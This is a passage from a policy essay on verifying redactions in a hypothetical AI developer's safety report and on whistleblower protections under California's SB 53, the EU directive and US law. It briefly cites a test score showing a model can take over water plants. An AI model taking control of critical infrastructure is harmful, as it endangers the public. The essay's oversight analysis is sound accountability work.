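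Larch must not choose which redactions the reviewer checks. If 30 of Larch's 200 redactions are unjustified and Larch knows which ones, it can hand over 20 of the other 170, and the reviewer will find nothing wrong. A random sample of 20 would miss all 30 only about 3 per cent of the time. Larch could also cheat by leaving its worst redactions off the list from which the sample is drawn. It should therefore number every redaction and commit to the list before anyone draws the sample, perhaps by publishing a hash of it.

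A simple count of mistakes gives equal weight to every redaction, even though the three mistakes could be a supplier's name, an office address and the score that shows the model can take over water plants. A reviewer should read every redaction that affects the report's main conclusions and a sample of the rest. The result also depends on the reviewer's judgement, so a second reviewer could read the same 20 redactions without seeing the first one's verdicts, and the two could publish how often they disagreed.

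Attackers and competitors would learn almost nothing from a published result such as "three of 20 redactions were unjustified", because it doesn't reveal the redacted text. Larch would therefore find it hard to argue that the figure had to stay secret. But sampling works only for marked redactions. If Larch wrote a vague summary and left the score out entirely, the omission wouldn't be on the list to sample.

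### Employees who know what is missing

Larch's own testers would notice that omission, because they produced the score. They see more than any reviewer and know what managers decided to leave out. But they risk their jobs if they report it. Disputes over outside contacts can end in dismissal, as they did for the three researchers at OpenAI.

When California's SB 53 protects a safety tester's report to the authorities, a confidentiality agreement can't prevent the report. An unnecessary redaction is a violation, so a tester could report one. A vague but accurate summary probably isn't a violation, so a tester who reported one would have to show that Larch's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. A large developer must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and inform its directors about the reports at least quarterly.

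An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 doesn't protect a tester who goes to a newspaper, and it doesn't cover outside reviewers such as METR's staff.

The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 and covers contractors as well as employees. The AI Office has had a confidential channel for reporting breaches since November 2025. Whistleblowers can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, usually within three months, or if the public is in imminent danger. People who reasonably believe that a disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and they can't sign these rights away. The directive does not override the protection of classified information.

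As of early December 2026, the United States appeared to have no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects people from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. That could protect outside reviewers as well as employees, but the act doesn't expressly rule out claims for breach of contract, and it doesn't help with conduct that is dangerous but legal. Securities rules also forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

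Employees may not know about these rights, or may not want to assert them against a company that controls much of their wealth. In May 2024, OpenAI dropped terms that had required employees to stay silent and had allowed it to revoke stock options they had already received, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. An employee with $2 million in such options would have had a strong reason to say nothing, even if a court would probably have refused to enforce the agreement.
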